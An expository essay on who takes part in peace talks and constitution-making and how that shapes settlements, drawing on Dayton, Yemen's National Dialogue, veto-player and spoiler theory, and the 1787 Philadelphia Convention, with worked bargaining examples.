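# Who is invited to peace negotiations and constitution-making, and what difference it makes

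## How people come to have a say in a founding negotiation

A founding negotiation is a set of talks that fixes the basic rules of a political order, usually through a peace settlement or a constitution. Before it begins, the person or body that calls the talks, known as the convenor, decides who will take part, or at least how participants will be chosen. Talks to end wars traditionally included only the leaders of the armed sides, but participation has been widening. In *Broadening participation in peace processes*, a guide for mediators, Paffenholz (2014) put the share of peace negotiations with some form of wider participation at one third in 2004, and rising.

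The talks that ended the war in Bosnia and Herzegovina in November 1995 were about as closed as peace talks get. The American envoy Richard Holbrooke and the former Swedish prime minister Carl Bildt convened them on a US Air Force base in Dayton, Ohio, under a news blackout. American and European lawyers had agreed on a draft constitution before the conference opened, and a handful of wartime leaders bargained over it, as O'Brien recounts in *The Dayton Constitution of Bosnia and Herzegovina*. The US State Department's Office of the Spokesman (1995) listed three delegations, from Bosnia, Croatia and Yugoslavia. Bosnian Serbs and Bosnian Croats had representatives on the base, but Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, spoke for the Serbs and the Croatian government spoke for the Croats. Either patron could have them sent out of a session.

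Yemen's 2013 National Dialogue Conference seated 565 delegates. It reserved half the seats for people from the South, 30 per cent for women and 20 per cent for young people. *What Makes or Breaks National Dialogues?* (Paffenholz, Zachariassen and Helfer, 2017) compares it with 16 other national dialogues, which are large formal negotiations that include political parties, civil society (churches, unions, women's organisations and other voluntary bodies) and often armed groups.

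Bosnia has been at peace ever since. Yemen was in open civil war by the spring of 2015, when *Can Inclusive Peace Processes Work?* (Paffenholz, 2015) cited it as a case where hostile elites and regional powers had destroyed a very inclusive process. These two cases don't show that closed talks work better, because Bosnia's armies were also exhausted, NATO had intervened, and Milošević wanted an end to economic sanctions. But they do raise the question of whether the choice of who takes part changes what a settlement contains and how long it lasts, and how anyone could tell.

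### Convenors and their guest lists

Paffenholz and colleagues found that governments whose survival is in doubt call broad talks like Yemen's more often than foreign diplomats, who rarely start them. These governments hope to win back legitimacy and steer the result. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, an earlier ceasefire obliged the parties to hold a dialogue. In Mali in 1991, the officers who had just overthrown the president called one, and in Somaliland in 1993, a council of clan elders led the mediation.

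Conveners can choose participants in several ways. The bluntest is to invite those who can go on fighting. Lanz, who studied how mediators decide whom to include, contrasts this practical need with the values of the mediators and their sponsors. The hard cases are those where the two conflict, as they did at Dayton. The war crimes tribunal in The Hague had indicted the Bosnian Serb leaders Radovan Karadžić and Ratko Mladić in July 1995, and Holbrooke refused to negotiate with them, so Milošević came in their place.

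Existing bodies can also appoint their own delegates. In Yemen the General People's Congress, a political party, received 112 places and filled them as it liked. Elsewhere, voters choose most of the members. Nepal's Constituent Assembly of 2008 had 240 members elected from local constituencies, 335 elected by a nationwide proportional vote and 26 named by the cabinet.

Quotas fix each group's share of delegates in advance. The Somali peace conferences of the early 2000s used a "4.5 formula", which gave each of the four main clans one share, about 22 per cent of the delegates, and all the minority clans together half a share, about 11 per cent, whatever their actual numbers. Somaliland instead gave each clan votes in proportion to its size.

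Finally, a mediator or a committee can invite people, sometimes after reading applications, as Yemen's organisers did for independent women, youth and civil society. Some armed groups tried to get in as civil society groups. The main parties tend to invite their allies, so Paffenholz suggests letting the parties and the mediation team name equal numbers of participants. Even invitations made in good faith can meet objections. In Burundi, Hutu negotiators objected to the women's groups because they saw many of them as speaking only for Tutsis.

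None of these methods guarantees that the participants will be representative. Egypt and Mali both appointed theirs. In Egypt in 2011, the ruling military council let a deputy prime minister choose the participants, critics dismissed the dialogue as rigged, and it produced no agreement. Mali's transitional government appointed about 1,500 people after taking advice from a commission that included unions, peasants, women and religious groups, and the conference opened the way to an elected government. In Paffenholz and colleagues' interpretation, the two cases differed in whether the people in power wanted broad participation.

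### Seven forms of involvement

People can also affect a negotiation without attending it. In 2015, Paffenholz distinguished seven forms of involvement, drawing on 40 case studies. She had counted nine a year earlier, so the divisions between them are partly a matter of judgment.

1. Direct representation at the table, through a delegation of one's own or through places inside somebody else's. Yemen's women had both: a separate delegation of 40, and a 30 per cent quota in the others.
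2. Observer status. At the Liberian peace talks of 2003 the bar association, an inter-religious council and a women's group watched from inside the room and worked with groups outside to push the parties towards a deal.
3. Consultations, official or unofficial, with selected groups or with the public. In Guatemala an official civil society forum ran beside the talks from 1994 to 1996, and about 80 per cent of its recommendations ended up in the peace agreement. The landowners' association was not part of it, and later lobbied against carrying the agreement out.
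4. Inclusive commissions, which help to run the process or put its results into effect. Kenya publicly advertised the posts on the commissions that followed its 2008 settlement, and parliament vetted the candidates.
5. High-level problem-solving workshops, where people close to the leaders meet unofficially and without pressure to agree. Georgians and Abkhaz held a series of these, the Schlaining process.
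6. Public decision-making, usually a referendum. Turkish Cypriots accepted a UN plan for Cyprus by a large majority, Greek Cypriots voted it down, and the process stopped there.
7. Mass action. Months of demonstrations in Nepal in 2006 pressed the parties to end both the war and authoritarian rule. Crowds can push the other way too: in Sri Lanka, Buddhist monks led protests against negotiating at all.

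### Seat, vote and veto

A seat is the right to take part in the negotiation itself, with a say in its decisions. How much influence a seat gives depends on the decision rule. The higher the threshold for approval, the fewer objectors it takes to block a proposal. In a working group of 40 people, 20 objectors can block a proposal under simple majority. Yemen's working groups required 90 per cent, so five objectors would have been enough in a group of that size. A committee then reworked the rejected text, and the threshold fell to 75 per cent on the next vote, when blocking would have taken eleven. The organisers sent deadlocks on the status of the South to a committee of eight northerners and eight southerners, so that nobody could simply outvote the South. Other rules aim to deny small parties a veto. Under South Africa's "sufficient consensus", a proposal could pass without unanimity if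 the parties judged indispensable agreed.

Delegates also have more influence when they vote together. At the Somali conference in Djibouti in 2000, 92 of the 100 women present declared themselves a "Sixth Clan", voted as a bloc and won a tenth of the seats in the transitional assembly. Women made up three times that share of Yemen's conference, but they rarely voted together and failed to pass much of what they wanted.

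A veto player is any party whose agreement is needed for a settlement to be reached or to last, even if it has no formal veto or seat at the talks. Egypt's generals, for example, had no delegation in the 2011 dialogue, and they ignored its working groups' recommendations.

A small group can end up deciding for a large assembly. At the Somali talks in Kenya between 2002 and 2004, attendance ranged from 300 to over 1,000, but a Leaders' Committee of 24 to 38 people, mostly faction leaders and representatives of rival governments, could veto anything the plenary discussed. When civil society members came to a committee meeting in January 2003, they were not let in, and a fight broke out. In the Congolese dialogue, all 362 delegates formally counted equally, but the armed parties made their deals elsewhere and consulted the rest afterwards. Nepal's senior politicians did much the same with an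 elected assembly of 601 members.

Yemen's careful voting rules failed when the delegates could not agree on how many regions a federal Yemen should have. The president of the dialogue gave the decision to a small committee, which drew six regions in two weeks, without consulting widely and against the wishes of the Houthis, the armed movement from the north.

A large assembly can legitimately leave drafting to a small group, since a thousand people cannot write a clause together. But it matters whether each party has somebody in the group and whether the full assembly can reject the draft. The Inclusive Peace & Transition Initiative, the Geneva research group that compared national dialogues, advises that participants need either a vote or a place in the body that decides. Harlander (2016) adds in *Supporting a national dialogue* that careless rules can drive frustrated delegates to vetoes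 and boycotts.

### Organised groups and ordinary citizens

Most of the people in these stories came as members of a party, a militia, a clan, a women's organisation or a similar group. Inclusion means giving such groups a part in the negotiation. Public participation means involving citizens directly, through consultations, submissions, elections or referendums. A process can have a lot of inclusion and little public participation, or the reverse.

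Only the government and the FARC guerrillas negotiated in Colombia's peace talks of 2012 to 2016, but the public participated extensively in other ways, as the Institute for Integrated Transitions describes in *Effective Participation in Political and Peace Negotiations* (2021). Citizens and groups sent in about 67,000 written proposals. Sixty victims of the war travelled to Havana, twelve at a time, to address the negotiators. Voters then narrowly rejected the agreement in a referendum, and the two sides partly renegotiated it before it took effect. In the Congolese dialogue, by contrast, hundreds of delegates from organised groups took part in the negotiations, and there was no referendum on what they agreed.

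The institute defends the Colombian arrangement as "inclusive enough". It argues that negotiators need secrecy to try out concessions and that every extra person in the room makes leaks and sabotage more likely, so participation should widen only as far as the talks can bear. It also warns that a party that wants the talks to fail can hide behind demands for more inclusion. The UN's definition of inclusivity, as quoted by the peacebuilding organisation Conciliation Resources, is similarly based on how far the views and needs of those affected are "represented, heard and integrated into a peace process", rather than on who has a seat. That leaves room for a party to claim that it has heard everybody when some people have only sent written submissions, which, unlike votes, give them no means of blocking a decision.

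### What it means for a settlement to last

A settlement can be called durable because its text stays in force, because the fighting does not resume, or because the people in power obey the rules. These are separate measures, and each needs a cut-off. Paffenholz and colleagues count fighting as an armed conflict if it causes at least 25 battle deaths in a year, and as a war if it causes more than 1,000. Papua New Guinea's conflict over the island of Bougainville caused 26 deaths in 1994, just enough to count as an armed conflict. To measure compliance, the researchers checked whether the signatories had carried out most, some, or few or none of an agreement's provisions after five years.

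Bosnia does very well on two of the measures. The Dayton constitution has been in force since December 1995, with a single amendment, and the peace has held for thirty years, as Bijelonja Muminović (2025) noted in *Thirty years after the Dayton Peace Agreement*. Bosnia does less well on compliance. It has carried out 83 per cent of the European Court of Human Rights' judgments against it, according to figures from the Parliamentary Assembly of Bosnia and Herzegovina, but not five key ones on discrimination in elections. The constitution reserves the three places in the presidency for a Bosniac, a Croat and a Serb. In 2009, in Sejdić and Finci, the court found that this discriminates against citizens from other groups, who cannot stand. The Council of Europe explains that carrying out the ruling requires amending the constitution, and that the country's political leaders would first have to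 agree on how. In April 2026, the council's secretary general was in Sarajevo, still asking them to act (N1, 2026).

So the measures can conflict. The rulings have not been implemented because the text has survived nearly unchanged. The minorities excluded from the presidency also had no delegation at Dayton, though nobody can know whether one would have changed the result.

Voters in Togo approved a new constitution after the National Conference of 1991. It formally remained in force, but President Eyadéma disregarded it until he died in office in 2005.

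### Selection effects

If researchers find that settlements from inclusive talks last longer, inclusion may be the cause, or inclusive talks may happen in places where settlements would last longer anyway. The second possibility is a selection effect, and it could be large.

Inclusion can appear to make settlements last even when it has no effect, if leaders who want a settlement are also more likely to open the talks to others. In a hypothetical set of 100 negotiations, 50 have leaders who want a settlement and 50 have hostile leaders. Whether or not the talks are open, 80 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second produce a lasting settlement. Willing leaders open the talks in 40 of their 50 cases, and hostile leaders in 10 of theirs. Of the 50 open negotiations, 34 then produce a lasting settlement (32 with willing leaders and 2 with hostile ones), compared with 16 of the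 50 closed ones. The success rate is 68 per cent with inclusion and 32 per cent without it, but the whole difference comes from the leaders' willingness to settle.

Inclusive talks may succeed partly because of the conditions that made them inclusive. Paffenholz and colleagues judged the attitude of national elites to be the most important influence on whether a dialogue reached an agreement and carried it out, and the same attitude decides how open the dialogue is to begin with. *Pushing the doors open*, a study of peacemaking in the civil wars of Africa and the Americas from 1989 to 2018, starts from the argument that civil society groups get in by mobilising protest or by building trust through dialogue. A society that can do either may have better prospects of peace anyway. Wanis-St. John and Kew, in *Civil Society and Peace Negotiations*, found that war resumed in many of the cases where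 civil society had no part in the talks, but they expressly did not claim that its absence was the cause.

The usual remedy is to compare cases in which leaders were similarly willing or similarly hostile. In the invented example, the gap then disappears. In real cases, someone has to judge how willing the leaders were, often years later and knowing how things turned out. The bias can also make inclusion look worse than it is, if mediators widen the talks mainly where a narrow deal has already failed.

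## Why adding or leaving out a party changes a settlement

Every party to a negotiation has a limit beyond which it would rather walk away than sign, and a settlement has to stay within the limits of every party whose agreement it needs. Suppose a government (A) and a rebel movement (B) are bargaining over what share of a region's oil revenue the region will keep. A will accept a share of up to 60 per cent, and B will accept at least 40 per cent. Any share from 40 to 60 per cent is therefore possible, and if the two split the difference they settle on 50.

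Now suppose a second rebel movement, C, also has to agree, and it accepts only 55 or more. The possible deals narrow to those from 55 to 60. If the army, D, also has to agree and accepts only 50 or less, no figure satisfies all four, and the war goes on even though A and B could have settled between themselves.

A deal has to be at or above the highest minimum that any party sets, and at or below the lowest maximum. Adding a party can narrow this range or leave it unchanged, but can't widen it. A fifth party that accepted anything from 30 to 70 would make no difference here, so the effect of adding parties depends on how extreme their limits are as well as on how many join.

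The political scientist David Cunningham uses this argument to explain why some civil wars last so long. He points out in *A veto player theory of conflict bargaining* (2011) that not every participant in a civil war is a veto player. In his data, reported in *The effects of veto players on conflict severity* (2012), a war with four veto players is nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as a war with two.

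In *Veto Players and Civil War Duration*, Cunningham (2006) traced other difficulties to additional veto players, besides a narrower range of deals. Parties hide their real limits, and with more parties there are more limits to guess. In Rwanda, which had only two combatants, both began negotiating early, and each could judge from its performance on the battlefield how much it needed to concede. Each party also has a reason to hold out and be the last to agree. Once A and B have moved to 55 to satisfy C, C can ask for 60, because A would still rather sign than fight. Alliances also shift during the talks, which makes it hard to simplify the negotiations by forming two stable blocs.

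Who takes part also affects which deal the parties reach. If they split the difference, they settle on 57.5 when C is in the talks and D is out, but on 45 when D is in and C is out. So B gains by inviting C, and A gains by inviting D.

If C can go on fighting, leaving it out of the talks doesn't remove its limit, so A and B can sign at 50 and still have a war. A rule that requires everyone's consent, on the other hand, turns a party that could never have fought on alone into a veto player. Some veto players are outside the country. *Transnational veto players in conflict negotiations* (2026) argues that cross-border groups can constrain what a state can promise in mediation, because their costs and incentives differ from the state's.

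The example has a single issue and fixed limits, but few real negotiations have either. If C would accept 48 in return for control of the local police, and the other three don't much care who runs the police, all four can agree on anything from 48 to 50. Limits also change as a war goes on. The political scientist William Zartman argued that wars become ripe for settlement when neither side can win, continuing hurts both, and both can see a way out.

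### When it pays to invite someone

The parties already in the talks have to weigh the risk of leaving out a veto player, C, against the concessions needed to include it. Let V be what a deal is worth to them, compared with having no deal. If C stays outside, the deal fails with probability p and is then worth nothing, so on average it is worth (1 − p)V. If C joins, that risk disappears, but the others have to give up something worth c to satisfy C, which leaves them with V − c. They are better off inviting C when V − c is greater than (1 − p)V, or equivalently, when c is less than pV.

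With V = 100 and p = 0.3, the deal without C is worth 70 on average, so the others should be willing to concede up to 30 to bring C in. Conceding 20 leaves them with 80, which is better than 70, but conceding 35 leaves them with only 65, and they would do better to leave C out.

The limit of 30 assumes, among other things, that a failed deal leaves the parties no worse off than no deal, which can be badly wrong. *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman, 2000) reports that about 300,000 people died after Angola's settlement collapsed in 1992, and more than 800,000 in Rwanda in 1994, far more than in the wars the agreements were meant to end. If failure leaves the others 50 worse off than no deal, the deal without C is worth only 55 on average, and it is worth giving up as much as 45 to include C.

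The limit of 30 also assumes that a seat removes the whole risk of C wrecking the deal. If C would still wreck it one time in ten, and the others have to make the concessions C demands whatever happens, the limit falls to 20. Some risk is likely to remain. UNITA, the Angolan rebel movement, signed the 1991 agreement and went back to war when it lost the election the next year. C's delegates may also be unable to speak for C's fighters. *Party Viability Factors in Peace Negotiations*, an evidence review by the United States Institute of Peace, started from the hypothesis that a party needs authority, legitimacy and continuity to make concessions and win them from others, and that including parties without these may make a settlement less likely.

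Even competent parties with complete information can fail to make a deal that would benefit all of them, because they may be unable to commit themselves to keeping it (Powell 2004). If C has to disarm before it receives its share of the oil money, the others will be tempted to keep the money, and C can see that in advance. Giving C a seat doesn't solve this unless C also gets a guarantee that would still hold after it disarms.

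The calculation also treats A and B as a single party. Removing a 30 per cent risk is worth 30 to them together, or 15 each if they share the benefit equally. If A bears the whole cost of 20, A loses 5 by inviting C while B gains 15. A will refuse unless B compensates it for the loss, even though the invitation would leave the two better off overall.

They may also have cheaper options. If guarding the pipeline against C costs 10 and always works, they have no reason to pay 20 to include C.

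Finally, nobody knows p, and C has good reason to exaggerate it. C can also raise it. When convenors give seats to those who can wreck a deal, excluded groups have a reason to acquire weapons or use the ones they have. The strength of that incentive depends on whether groups can tell what will earn them an invitation. Salzman (2008), in *Armed Groups in Peace Processes*, studied the talks that ended the Second Congolese War and found no clear strategy for deciding which armed groups got a seat.

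If a party can't disrupt the deal at all, p is zero and the limit is too, so the others have no self-interested reason to give up anything to include it. Proposals for negotiations after transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution) have to deal with the possibility that most people will be unable to disrupt a deal.

Some unarmed groups are not powerless in this sense. *Obstructing the Spoilers of Peace*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, notes that opponents of a peace agreement in a democracy who cannot use force can still work against it through institutions, the law and the media. The lobbying by Guatemala's landowners is an example. Adding an unarmed party can also make a deal more likely, as it did in Nepal, so c could well have been negative there. Talks between the king and the Maoist rebels had stalled, but after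 the uprising of April 2006 an alliance of seven political parties joined the negotiations, and a peace agreement followed in November. These parties had a mass movement behind them, however, and there is less reason to expect that groups with neither an army nor mass support would be invited.

### Spoilers

Stedman defines spoilers as leaders and parties who believe the emerging peace threatens their power, world view or interests, and who use violence to undermine it. They can be inside or outside the agreement. Inside spoilers sign and then cheat, usually secretly, because they want the process to continue for as long as it strengthens them. Outside spoilers tend to attack openly, for instance by assassinating moderates or timing massacres to coincide with progress in the talks.

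He distinguishes three types, mainly by their goals. Limited spoilers want something specific, such as a share of power or security for their followers, though they may be willing to die for it. Total spoilers want all the power and will not change their minds. Greedy spoilers fall in between, asking for more when the risk is low and less when it is high.

The states and organisations that oversee a peace agreement can respond to a spoiler in three ways:

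- Inducement means giving the spoiler what it wants. It suits limited spoilers, if the other parties can live with their demands.
- Socialisation means setting standards of acceptable behaviour, then rewarding and punishing the spoiler according to them, while trying to persuade it of their value. It suits greedy spoilers, who would treat simple concessions as an invitation to ask for more.
- Coercion means punishing the spoiler or reducing its capacity to do harm, and it is the only approach that Stedman thinks will work on total spoilers. It can involve force, but more often the overseers announce that the process will go ahead without the spoiler, as they did with the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, or threaten to withdraw their support and peacekeepers.

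Inducement seems to have worked in Mozambique, where the UN met costly demands from the rebel movement RENAMO in 1993 and 1994. RENAMO later lost an election, accepted the result and disarmed. In Angola, mediators kept offering UNITA a role in negotiations after it returned to war, which Stedman considers a questionable use of the same strategy. He suspects that mediators often choose inducement by default, without asking what kind of spoiler they face.

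A strategy aimed at one spoiler can help another. Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana, had signed the Arusha Accords, the 1993 power-sharing agreement with the rebels, but was not carrying them out. The UN's threat to withdraw its peacekeepers put pressure on him, but it also emboldened the CDR, a Hutu extremist party that was outside the agreement and wanted the peacekeepers gone.

All of this depends on identifying the type of spoiler correctly, and the people who do so are rarely neutral. Stedman points out that nobody is a spoiler until there is a peace process to spoil. If other parties sign an agreement without a movement and it fights on, their decision has made it a spoiler, even though its aims and methods may not have changed. An essay on E-International Relations, a website for students of the field, reports much criticism of the definition as narrow and pejorative. An article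 summarised in GSDRC's *Peace building and spoilers* adds that an imposed or badly designed process can encourage spoiling.

The label "total spoiler" is useful to a government that wants to keep a rival out. If the excluded rival fights, that seems to confirm the label, and if it offers to sign, the government can dismiss the offer as tactical. It is hard to see how the rival could prove the label wrong. Greedy and total spoilers are especially hard to tell apart, because a greedy party that runs little risk may behave exactly like a total one. Marie-Joëlle Zahar, a political scientist who criticised Stedman's approach, argued that a lasting peace requires bringing the parties that threaten it into the negotiation, and then making sure they don't acquire reasons to go back on their word.

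That advice works well enough for limited and greedy spoilers. It fails for total spoilers, if they exist, and Stedman offers at least one good candidate, the CDR, which took part in a genocide to prevent the accords from being carried out. But it is much easier to recognise such a party afterwards than when deciding whom to invite.

### Practical need and international norms

In *Who Gets a Seat at the Table?*, Lanz (2011) asks whether a party's participation would make a lasting settlement more likely, and whether it is consistent with the values of the mediators and the states that sponsor the talks.

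The decision is easy when the two answers agree. Nepal's political parties qualified on both counts. Lanz also treats Dayton as an easy case, though it looks harder. The Bosnian Serb leaders didn't want a settlement, and Belgrade had enough leverage over them to make their presence unnecessary. Leaving them out was therefore practical, and their indictments gave Holbrooke a respectable reason to do it.

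The answers conflict when a party is necessary but disreputable. Lanz's main example in 2011 was Hamas. It had won the 2006 Palestinian elections and controlled territory, but the United States and the European Union regarded it as a terrorist group and refused to deal with it in peace negotiations. The law can make it even harder to involve such a party. In 2010 the US Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist organisations support, including training and expert advice. Former president Jimmy Carter complained that the ban left peacemakers wondering whether they would be prosecuted.

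Mediators can get around this by keeping talks secret until they produce results, as in the talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization before the Oslo Accords of 1993. Lanz would also let practical need prevail in most cases. He argues that every side in a war has usually committed terrible crimes, and that mediators should be free to work with any group if doing so helps to build peace. He allows exceptions, citing the Munich Agreement of 1938 to show why, but sets an extremely high threshold for them.

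The opposite conflict arises when a party is respectable but would complicate the talks. For such parties, Lanz suggests regular consultations and public information instead of seats. Rwanda is again the cautionary example, because the political scientist Christopher Clapham argued that the Arusha Accords gave far too much weight in the transitional government to parties with no military strength, no territory and untested popular support, while leaving the Hutu extremists, who had power, expecting to lose it.

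This probably does not count against inclusion as such. Clapham objects both to giving weak moderates seats and to leaving out dangerous extremists, but excluding the moderates would not have brought in the extremists. If Stedman is right about the CDR, a seat would not have satisfied it, and protecting the accords from it mattered more than changing who took part.

Lanz presents his framework as initial reflections without systematic evidence, and it gives mediators limited guidance. There can be practical reasons to include people whose support will matter later, or to keep the talks small. International norms favour broad participation by civil society, but also the exclusion of suspected war criminals. Governments disagree too, as some Arab states did with Washington over Hamas. The framework's two questions help identify where people disagree, but someone still has to decide how much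 each consideration counts.

### Legitimacy

Mediators used to regard wider participation as an unnecessary disturbance. *The Politics of Inclusion in Peace Negotiations* (Mendes, 2024) argues that they now think it is needed despite the disruption, especially because they increasingly associate it with legitimacy and lasting peace. On this view, people are more willing to accept and defend rules when they accept the process that produced them. Negotiators who answer to the public should also find it harder to make a quick deal that suits them and ignores the causes of the war.

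The Oslo accords are the usual cautionary example. Anthony Wanis-St. John argued that secrecy and the exclusion of civil society prevented a broad constituency for peace from forming, and that this contributed to the failure to implement the accords. He may be right, but the accords also had violent opponents on both sides, and it is difficult to say how many of them a more open process would have won over. Secrecy also made it possible for the two sides to talk at all.

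Legitimacy can give the parties already in the talks a self-interested reason to include others. If public support reduces the risk of failure from 30 to 20 per cent, it is worth up to 10 to those parties in the earlier example. But this holds only if the public notices who took part, cares, and can help or hinder the settlement.

One objection to including more parties is that the benefits depend on reaching an agreement. The Institute for Integrated Transitions warns that overloading the talks can, in the worst case, make agreement infeasible and a more democratic order harder to achieve. Another objection is that a settlement can gain legitimacy in other ways than by giving parties seats at the talks. Voters who had no part in drafting a text can still approve or reject it in a referendum, although by then they can't change it.

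A seat may also be only for show. PeaceRep's *Strategies of inclusion in peacemaking* warns of box-ticking, where women or other groups get token places, organisers assume that all members of a group want the same things, and women's organisations have to compete with the rest of civil society for seats. The warring parties can exploit that competition. If the public realises that the places are token, it may well trust the process less than if the organisers had never promised to include these groups.

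### Fairness to people without power

Fairness is a reason to include people even if their inclusion doesn't make the settlement last longer. A constitution binds everyone in the country, and a peace agreement can decide who gets land back, who goes to prison and who commands the police. People who will have to live under those decisions have a claim to take part in making them, which political theorists call the all-affected principle. Unarmed people have at least as strong a claim as armed groups, since giving seats only to armed groups rewards the people who did the harm and leaves out their victims.

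According to the War Prevention Initiative's summary, Andreas Hirblinger and Dana Landau reviewed the academic literature and found three reasons for inclusion: to protect or empower particular groups, to make the process legitimate, and to transform relationships between groups. They prefer the last because they think lasting peace requires social and political change, which a fixed list of protected groups may not bring about.

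It's not obvious who counts as affected, though. Refugees abroad, neighbouring countries and people not yet born all have something at stake in a settlement, and there isn't room for everybody. Those who are included also need delegates, and a group with no army or party often has no agreed way to choose them. Its place may go instead to an organisation that has foreign donors and staff who speak good English.

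A seat at the talks can harm the people it is meant to help. Suppose a narrow deal has a 70 per cent chance of success and would be worth 10 to a group of displaced farmers, so that on average they can expect 7. With a seat they could double the value of the deal to 20, but the talks would become harder, and the farmers would be worse off if the chance of success fell below 35 per cent. This is a serious objection for anyone who wants the farmers to have a seat in order to improve their lives, and a weaker one for those who think the farmers are entitled to take part whatever the result. Even those who hold the second view should probably ask the farmers which they would prefer.

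A weak group needs someone with power to secure its seat, and often only the convenor or a foreign sponsor can do so. *Designing peace processes in multi-party civil wars* (Cunningham 2011) found that outsiders in Rwanda and Burundi had substantial influence over who could take part, what was on the agenda and how firmly the result would be enforced internationally. Outsiders can make a weak group's inclusion a condition of their money or troops, but they can't make the other parties welcome it. USIP's *Understanding Resistance to Inclusive Peace Processes* (2020), which examined resistance to inclusion in thirty peace and transition negotiations since 1990, observed that exclusion is often a catalyst for violent conflict. This suggests that some groups without power today will become a threat later, which gives the stronger parties a self-interested reason to include them, but no such reason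 to include groups that will remain powerless.

### Binding an assembly in advance

Choosing the participants is one way to influence a settlement, and instructing them is another. The political theorist Jon Elster, in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995), called the limits placed on a constitution-making assembly before it starts work "upstream constraints". The convenor may fix the subject and the procedure, and those who select the delegates may tell them how to vote. "Downstream constraints" come from whoever has to ratify the text, since the delegates must write something the ratifiers will accept.

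The people who call an assembly or choose its members often fail to limit what it does. Louis XVI called the Estates-General of 1789 largely to rescue the royal finances, and the clergy, nobles and commoners who chose the deputies gave many of them binding instructions. Within weeks of the opening, the commoners' deputies declared themselves a National Assembly. In July the assembly set the instructions aside, and it later wrote a constitution that reduced the king's powers.

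A convenor who is losing authority, as Louis was, cannot easily enforce limits on delegates who can claim to speak for the nation. The delegates' constituents are scattered and may not hear that their instructions were broken until it is too late.

A convenor can more easily enforce limits on an assembly when it has military force and the text needs its approval. In 1948 the United States, Britain and France, which occupied western Germany, told the leaders of the German states to convene an assembly and required a federal constitution. The state parliaments chose the delegates. When the occupiers objected in March 1949 that the draft was too centralised, the assembly revised it, although the occupiers also gave up some of their demands. The delegates who met in Philadelphia in 1787 had no such supervision and exceeded their mandate.

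## The Philadelphia Convention of 1787

The convention's mandate came from the Congress of the Confederation, where the thirteen American states had managed their common affairs since 1781, with one vote each. Under the Articles of Confederation, which defined its powers, Congress couldn't levy taxes. Changing the Articles required the consent of Congress and all thirteen state legislatures. In 1782 Rhode Island's refusal was enough to stop Congress from collecting an import duty.

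### Who called the convention and who came

In September 1786, commissioners from five states met at Annapolis, Maryland, and asked for a larger convention in Philadelphia the following May. Virginia and five other states chose delegates before Congress had responded, while others waited for its permission, as Teaching American History's *The Two Authorizations of the Constitutional Convention* explains. Congress gave permission on 21 February 1787, but only for "the sole and express purpose of revising the Articles of Confederation", according to the official record in CSAC's *Confederation Congress Calls the Constitutional Convention, 21 February 1787* (2024). The delegates were to report back to Congress and the legislatures, which would decide whether to accept the changes.

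Whether this limit bound anyone is still disputed. *This Resolution Suggests Congress Did Agree to a Broad Constitutional Convention*, published by the Independence Institute, an advocacy group, argues that Virginia had already called the convention in December, that the early states had given their delegates wider powers, and that Congress was only expressing an opinion. But at least one legislature copied the limit into its own resolution, which CSAC also reprints. So the delegates probably arrived with different mandates, depending on when their states had chosen them.

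The state legislatures appointed 70 men, of whom 55 attended at some point and 39 signed the Constitution, according to the National Archives' *Meet the Framers of the Constitution*. Teaching American History's *List of Delegates by State* counts 73 appointments and 18 refusals, which also leaves 55. The 39 include John Dickinson, who was ill and whose name George Read signed for him, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The delegates*. Three delegates present on the last day, Elbridge Gerry, George Mason and Edmund Randolph, refused to sign.

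Rhode Island sent no delegates. Its government had issued paper money to help debtors, and its leaders feared what a stronger national government would do. Virginia appointed Patrick Henry, a former governor and its most famous orator, but he declined because he "smelt a rat", as Klein reports on History.com. Richard Henry Lee, another Virginian who would later oppose the Constitution, declined too. These opponents were not excluded, but by staying away they left the drafting to men who mostly wanted a stronger government.

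### One vote for each state

Before the convention opened, Pennsylvania's delegates wanted the populous states to refuse the others an equal vote. Virginia's delegates talked them out of it, as Carlsen (2012) recounts in *The Impact of Institutional Design on Deliberative Assemblies*. The Virginians thought it would be easier to persuade the small states to give up their equality during the talks, for the sake of an effective government, than to make them surrender it at the start. Carlsen thinks the small states would have refused to take part without an equal vote.

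Each state had one vote, whatever its population, and a majority of its delegates decided how to cast it. If they split evenly, the state's vote counted for neither side. A motion passed if more states voted for it than against it, so 18 of the 55 delegates could in theory have passed one.

Legislatures also set the number of delegates who had to be present for their state to vote. New York required two of its three. Robert Yates and John Lansing, who opposed a stronger national government, left on 10 July, so Alexander Hamilton, the remaining delegate, could no longer cast the state's vote. New Hampshire's delegates did not arrive until 23 July, so the convention never had more than eleven states voting at once.

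The delegates met behind closed doors and agreed not to publish anything said there. Dougherty and Bakker (2014), in *The Power of the Lower South*, describe the purpose as more candid discussion, and it must also have been easier to change one's mind without an audience. Secrecy also meant that people like Henry had no reliable way to find out, until the text was finished, that the delegates had begun discussing a replacement for the Articles within a week of opening.

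### Equal seats in the Senate

On 29 May Randolph presented Virginia's plan for a national legislature, in which more populous states would have more seats in both chambers. Roger Sherman of Connecticut proposed giving every state the same number of seats in the upper chamber, which became the Senate. His motion failed in June by six states to five.

New York, one of the five that historians call the small states, had the fourth-largest population. It voted with the other four because two of its delegates, Yates and Lansing, outvoted the third, Hamilton, so who a state sent could matter as much as its size. Georgia, the smallest state, voted with the large ones because it expected to grow.

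The small states then threatened to leave. *The Effects of the Great Compromise on the Constitutional Convention of 1787* (Dougherty and Hitefield, 2023) reports that Dickinson, a Delaware delegate who favoured a stronger government, warned James Madison that the small states "would sooner submit to a foreign power" than to domination by the large ones. On 16 July the convention voted five states to four, with Massachusetts divided, to give the states equal seats in the Senate and seats by population in the House of Representatives.

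Only ten states took part in that vote. New York would surely have voted for equal seats if Yates and Lansing had stayed. New Hampshire and Rhode Island probably would have too, since *Interpreting the Debates*, which follows the political scientist David Robertson, places both outside the coalition Madison was counting on. If New Hampshire and Rhode Island had been present in June, Sherman's motion might have passed seven to six, five weeks earlier. So the absences seem to have made equal seats harder to win. The small states won them anyway because they could vote as equals at the convention and credibly threaten to leave.

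The Senate's composition also affected what powers the delegates were willing to give it. Madison had been content for the Senate to appoint federal judges, but once he expected the northern states to control it, he wanted the president to appoint them.

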